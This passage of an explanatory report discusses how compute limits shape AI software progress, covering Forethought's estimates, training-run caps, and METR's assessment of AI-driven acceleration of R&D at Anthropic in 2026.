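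Whitfill and colleagues' strongest assumption is that compute, rather than researchers' time, limits progress. They tested a version that also counts human researchers, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving compute growth slowed the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But the main model rules out a rapid feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that improves software while the supply of chips stays fixed. They say the model would stop being accurate once such a loop began.

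### Methods whose value depends on scale

Slower compute growth could reduce software progress by limiting the size of training runs, as well as the number of experiments. Between 2017 and 2023, larger training runs raised the Transformer's estimated advantage over the LSTM about 1.29-fold a year without any new discovery. The advantage would have stopped growing if training runs had stayed the same size.

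If compute is frozen, software has to close Davidson's 10,000-fold gap alone. Forethought gives a 21,400-fold software gain for 2017 to 2025, when compute was growing, and at that rate closing the gap would take 7.4 years. With compute held fixed, the gain over the same period is 155-fold, and closing the gap would take 14.6 years. Even 14.6 years may be too short, because a forecaster can't count on another invention as large as the Transformer.

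This also affects proposals to limit training runs. Forethought discusses a proposal to cap them at 10²⁴ FLOP. It assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. After ten years at that rate, a run at the cap could match a current run of about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If most of the threefold rate came from larger runs, the cap would remain effective for much longer.

Forethought, however, suggests that each level of compute may have its own pool of useful methods, which researchers can explore only once they have enough compute to work at that scale. Few people have run experiments at the scale of the largest current models, so many good methods may still be undiscovered there. If compute rose to 10³² FLOP and then stopped, researchers might find improvements that would have been useless or undetectable at 10²⁷. Software progress could then be faster after the freeze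 than the history of smaller models suggests.

Forethought supports this idea with two analogies. The human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do many things no other primate can. And organizing 10,000 people well probably gains more than organizing ten. These analogies make the idea plausible but are little evidence of how many methods remain to be found or how long finding them would take. Some measurements support the argument that progress would slow, though they come mostly from small models and one very large invention.

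### Faster progress at Anthropic

More recent evidence suggests that AI has started to speed up its own development. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on about 11 weeks of access to internal data and on interviews with staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges, from the index and other evidence, that progress on well-specified tasks roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

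METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current speedup to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but considers this share very uncertain. If the estimate is right, the 1.9-fold pace would have been only about 1.2-fold without AI, which helped mostly by assisting human researchers. In informal polls, employees said the latest model made them as much as 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

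A doubling of the pace of progress on this index could require much more than a doubling of the software multiplier. Suppose the index rises with the logarithm of effective compute, and before the acceleration training compute grew 5-fold a year and software improved 3-fold, for a total of 15-fold. Progress 1.9 times as fast would require effective compute to grow 15^1.9, or about 170-fold, a year. If training compute still grew 5-fold, software would have to supply the remaining 34-fold. The ends of METR's interval for the index would imply 12-fold and 390-fold instead of 34-fold. This is a rough illustration, since nobody has shown that the index tracks effective compute so neatly, but the 3-fold rate might describe 2026 very poorly.

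METR cautions that the index may exaggerate the improvement in general ability because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent change look larger. But progress could speed up further if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, though its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

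Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

The findings cover only one company and one year, but they are a good reason not to assume that software progress will continue at its 2017–2025 rate. They also cast doubt on the assumption that research labor matters little, although METR's statement is about training compute, and compute for experiments may have grown faster. In a forecast made now, compute growth and the amount of research that AI can do may matter as much as the historical rate of software progress.
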